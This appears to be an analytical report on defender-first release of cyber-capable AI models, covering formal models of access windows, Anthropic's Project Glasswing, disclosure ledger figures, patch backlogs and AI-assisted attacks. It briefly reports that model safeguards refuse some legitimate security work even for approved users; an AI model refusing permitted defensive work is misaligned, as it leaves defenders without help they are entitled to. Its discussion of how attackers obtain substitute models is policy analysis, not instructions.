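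These rates show who would gain from immediate release. With the main example's values, 39% of capable attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute after a year, so release would give new access to a larger share of the defenders. If defenders found substitutes faster than attackers, release would give new access to a larger share of the attackers. Opportunists can't easily pursue substitutes, so release would give new access to nearly all of them.

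### Whether defenders finish in time

Early access protects nobody until defenders have used it to put protection in place. Commey calculates the chance that they do so before attackers get a substitute and before the window ends:

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

μ (mu) is the yearly rate at which selected defenders turn access into working protection, so they take 1/μ years on average. The attackers' substitute rate is λ, the length of the window in years is τ, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes within the window.

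Suppose the window lasts six months, and attackers also need six months on average to get a substitute, so λ = 2. If defenders need 146 days on average, then μ = 2.5. The fraction is 2.5/4.5, or 0.556, and the part in brackets is 0.895, so the chance of success is about 0.50. If defenders need only 63 days, μ is about 5.8 and the chance rises to 0.73. The next table adds other window lengths and a case from the paper with slow defenders and fast attackers.

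| Average time defenders need | Average time attackers need | 3-month window | 6-month window | 1-year window | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 days | 6 months | 64% | 73% | 74% | 74% |
| 146 days | 6 months | 38% | 50% | 55% | 56% |
| 2 years | 3 months | 8% | 10% | 11% | 11% |

In the last case, a full year of early access succeeds only 11% of the time, and extending it would hardly help. A three-month window for the fastest defenders does better than an unlimited window for defenders who need 146 days. A developer with money to spend on protection may therefore achieve more by helping recipients test and install patches than by delaying the release further.

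Defenders all face the same attackers, so even with a 50% chance of success, the share protected in time can be well above or below half. If defenders need 146 days on average, 19% will have finished if a substitute appears after one month, compared with 71% if none appears before the six months are over.

The 63-day case is probably too optimistic, because Edgescan's figure leaves out the time needed to find a flaw and write a patch. In Landolt and colleagues' game, a defender with Mythos Preview needs about ten weeks to ship a patch for one flaw, and installation takes another nine, for a total of 134 days, which is close to the slower case. Installation may also be getting slower. Organisations' median patching time was 32 days in an earlier edition of Verizon's annual report, according to Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch*. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* reported that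 it had grown by 11 days in a year. If waits followed the pattern in Commey's formula, a median of 43 days would mean an average of about 62.

However, when Yun and colleagues examined more than 4,000 flaws that OSS-Fuzz had found in open-source software, very long waits for a fix were much more common than that pattern predicts. This matters even if the average is correct. Suppose that 90% of defenders need two weeks on average and the other 10% need 72 weeks. The overall average is still 63 days, but the chance of success in the half-year window rises from 73% to 86%. For the slow group, it is only 20%. A developer therefore needs to know how long the slowest defenders take and whether they include hospitals or power companies.

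### Which policy comes out best

Commey ranks the four policies by adding up the benefits of access, then subtracting the harm from attacks and a one-off penalty for releasing something that can't be withdrawn. Higher scores are better. In the main example, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores −1.067, open weights with safeguards −1.112, controlled access −1.459 and minimally restricted weights −1.955. The first two are nearly tied. The best window is close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, so its length is not a recommendation.

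Each of the four policies is best under some conditions. Minimally restricted weights are best when opportunists would do very little harm, because safeguards then have little to prevent. Open weights with safeguards are best when misuse is moderate, and a defender-first window is best when there is more. Controlled access is best when misuse is severe and capable attackers are slow to find substitutes.

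Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, and repeated the exercise with narrower and wider ranges for those inputs.

| Best policy | Narrow ranges | Main ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 7.7% | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Defender-first window or safeguarded open weights | 91.8% | 74.9% | 57.1% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 0.5% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

*Share of combinations in which each policy had the highest score.*

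In the main ranges, safeguarded open weights came out best in 43.6% of the input combinations and the defender-first window in 31.3%. These percentages are not the probabilities that each policy is best. Controlled access had four times the share in the wide ranges that it had in the narrow ones, although no new evidence lay behind the change. An advocate of any of the four policies could find plausible inputs that favour it.

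The exercise is more useful for showing which inputs matter. Controlled access's share of wins fell from 25.3% to 12.9% as substitutes went from slow to fast, and rose from 2.5% to 38.2% as the harm from opportunists went from low to high. So although the paper is mainly about substitutes, its results depend even more on how much damage opportunists would do.

### Why the two windows differ

With the same inputs, extending the window from one year to Commey's 1.72 years raises the chance that defenders finish in time only from 70% to 72%. The later months are worthwhile mainly because they delay misuse by the public and the harm from releasing weights that nobody can recall. Landolt and colleagues include neither factor, and they don't distinguish between hosted access and open weights.

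These formal models also treat all defenders as a single player who gets the new AI system on the first day. In Commey's main example, a defender-first window reaches only about half as many defenders as open weights would. Real programmes can differ widely in how many defenders they reach. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), OpenAI has described extending its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, whereas Mythos Preview went to a small closed circle.

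Adding substitutes to Landolt and colleagues' game would probably shorten the best window. If an equally good open-weight model came out 16 weeks into a 24-week window, the last eight weeks would give defenders no advantage, but the delay would still hurt the developer. The measured lags of roughly four to seven months suggest this could easily happen.

The papers also differ on the developer's interests. Landolt and colleagues treat delay as harmful to the developer, which may therefore release a model sooner than society would want. Commey points out that restricting a model can be profitable, because customers have to keep paying for access, so a developer might also wait too long. A company that wants its model to become an industry standard has the opposite incentive and may publish the weights too early.

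### When flaws arrive faster than repairs

Neither paper includes a steady stream of new flaws, although a model that is good at finding flaws will produce one. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows that delays can become long even when a team can fix flaws faster than they arrive. If Postroom's programmers can fix 12 flaws a month and 10 arrive, the average flaw takes half a month from report to patch. If 11.5 arrive, it takes two months, because the average time in months is one divided by the team's spare monthly capacity.

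*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) combines such a queue with a growing crowd of attackers around each unpatched flaw. In one version, defenders stay in control only if they find flaws faster than the crowd grows and have enough spare capacity to patch them. Giving both sides equally improved AI can break one of these conditions even if the other still holds. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) simulates 260 connected systems in which AI has made finding flaws eight times as fast. Doubling repair capacity reduced the risk score to 0.66, while weakening the connections between systems by 60% reduced it only to 0.83, although the abstract suggests that weakening connections can be more effective. These results are all theoretical and use invented inputs, but they give a developer good reason to check how many reports its early recipients can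 handle.

### What a developer would have to measure

Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured well enough to settle a release decision. They are the first six rows of the next table. The last two rows are inputs that Commey or Landolt and colleagues had to choose themselves.

| Quantity | Why it matters | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| How soon capable attackers could get an adequate substitute by any route | Determines how long a delay holds them back | Lags of open-weight models, which are only one route |
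| How soon ordinary defenders could get and legally use one | Shows whom a delay hurts | Very little |
| How long defenders take to get from access to installed protection, including the slowest | Determines whether a head start works | Patching surveys, which cover only the last stage |
| How many attackers would act only after a public release, and how much harm they would do | Often decides between open weights and restriction | Histories of earlier attack tools |
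| How much protection wider participation adds, and how easily each side turns the model into results | Determines the value of open access | A few tests comparing attack with repair |
| How often safeguards block defenders, how long an exemption takes, and whether sensitive data can stay on the defender's own systems | Determines the cost of hosted access to defenders | One well-documented incident, at Hugging Face |
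| Which systems the early recipients protect | Shows who remains exposed | Partial lists of participants |
| What a week of delay costs, compared with a week of attacks | Sets the length of the window | The developer's own accounts, for the first half |

A developer doesn't need equally precise figures for all of these. In Landolt and colleagues' game, the speed of writing and testing patches had the largest effect on the defender's welfare, and the speed of reverse-engineering patches had the smallest. The harm from opportunists matters most for choosing between controlled access and open weights, but it is hard to measure in advance because they act only once the model is public.

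The time defenders need is easier to measure, since a developer can ask early recipients to report when they receive access, when they ship a patch and when their users install it. Public records can't replace these reports because, as Mosk notes in a study of early access that relies on such records, a vendor's fix doesn't show whether or when users installed it. Commey suggests tying the end of a window to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems. Commey also suggests reviewing the decision if a foreign developer publishes comparable weights, the cost of running such models falls sharply, or the promised protection doesn't arrive.

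## What happened when developers gave defenders access first?

Unlike the single defender in the formal models, real defenders got access to Anthropic's strongest models at different times. About 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview in April 2026, another 150 got access in June, and independent researchers could not apply for a Mythos model until October. By then, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which was only slightly weaker at cybersecurity tasks.

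### The terms of Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws before comparable models became common. Most of the 11 outside launch partners were large American technology companies, such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cisco. The bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation also took part. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Like OSS-Fuzz, the programme favoured software makers, whose fixes can protect many users at once.

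Participants could scan their own programs and open-source ones. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. Split evenly, the credits come to about $2 million per organisation, enough for a hundred searches like the one that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. Computing costs therefore probably did not limit the launch group. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, far less than the credits, although open-source maintainers would have to deal with many of the reports.

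For flaws that had no patch yet, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, of the details. Once it publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic knew them when it published the hash and has not altered them since. Until then, attackers can learn nothing useful from the hash.

### How access widened

On 2 June Anthropic admitted 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water, healthcare and communications, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The article also cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had received access. In August Anthropic made the newer Mythos 5 available through security companies' products, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen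 Cyber Defense* (2026). It also created a fund of $35 million in credits to help open-source developers fix flaws.

The largest change came on 6 October, when Anthropic began accepting general applications for access to its Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, each with weaker safeguards than the last.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
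|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Testing power grids, flight systems or payment networks |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None, because the US government takes part in each review |

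Applicants must prove their identity and describe their security work. Organisations must also meet security requirements, such as replacing access keys at least every seven days. At every access level, Anthropic prohibits extortion, the mass destruction of data and attacks that knock a service offline. It records most customers' use to look for abuse, which is a problem for defenders who are not allowed to let sensitive code leave their own systems. It plans to let eligible organisations store these records in cloud systems they control, but had not made this option generally available when it published the rules.

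### Restricting models or checking users

OpenAI had started with a different approach. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, gives vetted people a version of a model that refuses fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that the company was focusing less on restricting what its models could do and more on verifying who used them. OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted users, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing.

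OpenAI says approved users still may not steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without permission. It also offered $10 million in credits for defensive work, and gave the American and British government testing centres access to GPT-5.4-Cyber so they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

By October the two companies' methods looked much more alike. Both verified who their users were, monitored what they did and relaxed safeguards for legitimate work. The important difference had been in the spring, when an independent researcher could ask OpenAI for a more permissive model but could not apply for Mythos Preview as an individual. OpenAI's approach relied more on identity checks, which an attacker might pass with stolen documents or a plausible story. Neither company has published how many approved users misused their access, so it is hard to say which struck the better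 balance that spring.

Everyone else gets models with stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, though people can still use them to review code, patch known flaws and sort through security alerts. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic's Dianne Penn admitted to Axios that the safeguards would also affect some legitimate security work. Even approved users should expect some refusals, according to the programme's rules.

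### What the early recipients fixed

Anthropic reported on 22 May that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities they rated as serious. The internet company Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported that Glasswing had helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities by October.

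Mozilla's result is more informative because it counts repairs. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla was unusually well placed to do this because it has paid staff who know the code, it decides when to release a fix, and its browser updates automatically on most users' machines.

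Other large companies also sped up. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release, and Oracle told Anthropic that it was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These are the partners' own accounts, and most partners have not said how many flaws they have fixed. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article that checked the claims about Glasswing, pointed out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the programme. If Microsoft or Cisco quietly repairs a flaw in its own software, no public count will include it.

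### The public ledger

Anthropic publishes a running count and a ledger of individual findings for open-source software. Coopersmith (2026) shared the first figures with a security mailing list in May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for 2 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
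| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Over those five months, maintainers received about 640 reports a month and fixed just under 100. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 reports still open, even if Anthropic sent no more. That estimate is probably too high, since many of the reports are recent and fixes take time. But the backlog will keep growing unless maintainers fix reports as fast as new ones arrive.

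Patrick Garrity drew a harsher conclusion in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and called this "a staggering failure". Poireault (2026) repeated the figure in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* and contrasted it with the thousands of flaws reported.

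Cornelißen compared the two sets of numbers and found that both were accurate. The ledger lists 217 findings as "fixed." The 629 are all the reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger number is the better measure of protection, because a patch works either way. It may be too low, since Anthropic has to search for unannounced patches and could miss some.

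Garrity also misread the ledger's duplicates, which jumped from two in September to 1,670 in November. He took the jump as proof that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the jump came mostly from Anthropic tidying its records. That is also embarrassing, because Anthropic had already reported many of the duplicates, so maintainers may have spent time reading about the same bug twice.

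There is better evidence that others found the same flaws. In an earlier review of the ledger, VulnCheck noticed several patches that predated Anthropic's report to the maintainer. The security company AISLE had also found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it, so the head start added nothing for any of these flaws.

Both companies have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells the model and VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities. Cornelißen noted that VulnCheck's review ends with an advertisement for its products.

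### Checking, patching and installing

Finding a flaw makes users safer only after someone confirms that it is real, a maintainer fixes it, and users install the fix. Mythos Preview sped up the search for flaws, so the backlog moved to these later steps.

Anthropic pays six outside firms to check findings, and by November they had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws. They are falling further behind. On 8 October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported just over 29,000 possible flaws, of which about 6,000 had been reviewed. Less than four weeks later, the total had grown by almost 9,000, but the firms had reviewed only a few hundred more.

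Even confirmed flaws may not reach maintainers for a while. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports through them. Some of the others were duplicates or bugs that nobody intended to fix, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws remain unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. This is awkward for a programme meant to help defenders, because an attacker with a similar model could find a flaw before the maintainer hears of it.

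One way around the queue is to send maintainers reports that nobody has checked. Anthropic had sent 3,225 reports straight to maintainers by November, often because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Its free service, OSS Scanner, now does this for any open-source project that joins. The risk is that maintainers then have to do the checking. VulnCheck reports that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 reports from the scanner. Its maintainers rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, rated six low severity and had not yet assessed the other nine.

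Those figures and Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real can both be right, even though they look very different. The 94.2% covers only findings that the outside firms reviewed, and it includes real bugs that a maintainer considers harmless or already knew about. Curl is also one of the most carefully examined open-source programs, so its remaining flaws may be unusually hard to find, and the scanner might do better on a neglected library.

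On 26 October the curl project stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws and asked people to post them publicly instead, because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports. For those flaws, it has in effect returned to full disclosure, this time at the maintainers' request.

Checking findings carefully before reporting them seems to help. Cornelißen's own small project confirmed every flaw and included a way to reproduce it before contacting a maintainer. It reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them, compared with the earlier figure of 12%. A project that small can choose cooperative maintainers, so the method would probably work less well with thousands of reports.

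How quickly flaws are patched also depends on who owns the code. In May, Anthropic announced that companies using Claude Security, a product based on one of its public models, had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source maintainers had patched only 97 of the flaws reported to them by then. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Some of those volunteers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

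Anthropic's two-week average for patching a serious flaw understates the problem because it can include only flaws that have already been patched. At the time, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. If a maintainer fixes one flaw in two weeks and leaves six others unpatched for a year, the average stays at two weeks until the year is up. By November, 1,452 of the 5,087 reports had received no reply. From January, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a response instead of 30.

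Nobody has comparable figures for installation. According to the dashboard, a released patch may not be widely installed. Administrators also have more patches to test than ever. In October Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). If each patch needs testing, finding more flaws can lengthen the patch gap for all of them.

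### Defenders without access

Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The headline sums up a common objection that a private company was choosing which defenders would be strongest. Several launch partners sell security products, so early access may have given them an advantage over smaller competitors as well as attackers.

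A business like Postroom's vendor would not have been on anyone's list for early access in April. Thousands of offices depend on its mail server, but it is neither famous nor part of the internet's core. If its product uses an open-source library that Anthropic scanned, its customers might have benefited indirectly. But the missing check is in the vendor's own code, which nobody with Mythos Preview had any reason or right to examine. The vendor could have searched that code with a public model, which Anthropic says can find many flaws but not the most sophisticated ones.

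The October rules would let this vendor apply for Defense Access and expect an answer in about two days. To get Red Team Access without an established credential, a small firm that tests other companies' networks must be at least a year old and have two certified testers, among other evidence. Existing Glasswing members move straight to Specialized Access. Newcomers can get it only after a review that involves the US government, so a foreign electric utility that wants it depends on that government as well as on Anthropic.

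Early access has to be limited to selected users, because each additional user could leak or resell it. CERT had this problem when someone leaked the reports it had shared with about 50 vendors. At Glasswing's launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run such work. That would answer the complaint about private power, but the body would still have to decide whom to admit.

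### The government's intervention

Hours after Anthropic announced the June expansion, the Trump administration signed what CyberScoop called a scaled-back executive order on AI security. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the order's main proposal, a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not require a licence.

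On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, using export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

Lawfare argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. The order is formally voluntary, so a developer can release a model without asking. But a developer that has watched the government force a competitor to withdraw its models has good reason to ask first, and OpenAI's restraint suggests that developers now take government requests seriously. The arrangement is harsher than ordinary licensing in one respect. Applicants for an ordinary license can usually read the criteria and appeal a refusal, but The Information reported in early November that the administration was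 refusing to release information about its testing framework.

The action worked because Anthropic's models ran on servers the company controlled. The Commerce Department could not have recalled GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights became available the same month. Strict treatment of hosted models could therefore push some users towards models that no government can withdraw. Defenders can also lose access in the middle of their work, and three weeks is a long time for a team partway through repairs or investigating a break-in.

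### Attacks in the autumn

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the centre found that attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access. Commey listed both among the routes to a substitute. Withholding Mythos from the public does nothing to stop attackers from using open models, and preventing resale depends on how well every developer polices its accounts.

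The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the centre did not consider them novel. It believed that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. If so, many of the attackers probably used known flaws, weak passwords and careless settings. A programme that finds new flaws in important software does little against such attacks unless the victims install the fixes.

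Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator learned of 830 breaches involving unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, roughly an eightfold rise in the daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. These figures give only a rough idea of the scale, because breaches come to light at different speeds and a single compromised supplier can lead many companies to file reports at once.

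On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Power and water companies were among the organisations that joined Glasswing in June. The warning does not show whether attackers had less success against them than against companies outside the programme.

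The timing fits the spread of open models, since GLM-5.3 came out in August and the British centre dates the rise from September. It could also be a coincidence. Attack tools were improving in the same months, and investigators who expect to find AI may look harder for it.

### How many flaws attackers exploited

More than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck, which supplied the figures, attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

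A steady percentage sounds reassuring, but it implies that the number of exploited flaws doubled.

| | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded vulnerabilities | Under 50,000 | Over 100,000 |
| Share exploited | About 1.4% | About 1.4% |
| Implied number exploited | Under 700 | Over 1,400 |

The 2026 number will probably grow, because attackers have had little time to use flaws that became public in October or November.

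VulnCheck's own half-year report suggested a much smaller change. At the pace of the first half of 2026, attackers would have newly exploited about 990 flaws in the full year, 12% more than in 2025. If that count were comparable with the 1.4% figure, attackers would have started exploiting about 200 flaws a month since July, up from about 80. That would fit the alarming reports from the autumn. But the half-year report seems to count flaws by when attackers first used them, while the 1.4% seems to describe flaws by the year they became public. The size of the increase is uncertain until VulnCheck publishes a count for all of 2026 on one basis.

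The number of recorded flaws is also an imperfect measure of danger. In examining the surge, Epoch AI looked only at flaws from 21 well-known organisations such as Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla, because less reputable sources can fill the record with trivial reports. Epoch AI was almost certain that easier discovery explained some of the increase, but not that it explained all of it. If many of the extra records are trivial, a steady 1.4% exploitation rate would mean that attackers are exploiting a larger share of the serious flaws.

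Garrity traced 442 of the year's vulnerabilities to Anthropic's researchers, about half a percent of the total, so their work on open-source software can't explain much of the surge. Attackers had exploited two of the 442. He took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, but a successful programme would also produce a low number, since it aims to fix flaws before anyone attacks them. At the general rate of 1.4%, about six of the 442 would have been exploited. The difference could easily be due to luck, or it could be because many of the 442 are recent.

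### Why the effect of the head start is still unknown

Some defenders had a longer head start than others. GLM-5.3 is a reasonable marker for the end of the head start, although that model was somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview.

| Who | Could use a Mythos model from | Time before GLM-5.3's release in August |
|---|---|---|
| Launch partners and about 40 others | 7 April | Four to five months |
| 150 more organisations | 2 June | Two to three months |
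| Customers of partner security companies | August | Little or none |
| Vetted individuals and other organisations | 6 October | None |

All of these periods are shorter than the 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues recommended. Most defenders got no head start, except through patches that others wrote. A worldwide rise in attacks is therefore weak evidence about whether early access helped the people who had it.

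Mosk's finding that exploitation did not rise at firms with early access is more direct evidence. If the number of exploited flaws really doubled overall, these firms did better than average. But Anthropic chose organisations that were already large and skilled, and their customers may patch faster than other firms' customers, so they might have done just as well without the model.

Counting repairs doesn't answer the question either, because nobody knows how many of Mozilla's 271 flaws an attacker would have found and used. Epoch AI's experiments with GLM-5.3 showed that Firefox was still open to attack afterwards. Those attacks started from newly published fixes, so a thorough search for old flaws does not remove the danger from new patches. The search may still have helped, since without it the model might have needed less time or had more flaws to choose from.

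A stronger test would compare similar programs whose makers got access in April, June and October, and record when attackers first used a flaw in each and when customers installed the fixes. Anthropic promised in May to publish much more detail about its partners' findings once the patches were widely installed. If those details included dates, outsiders could count how many flaws the partners fixed before August.
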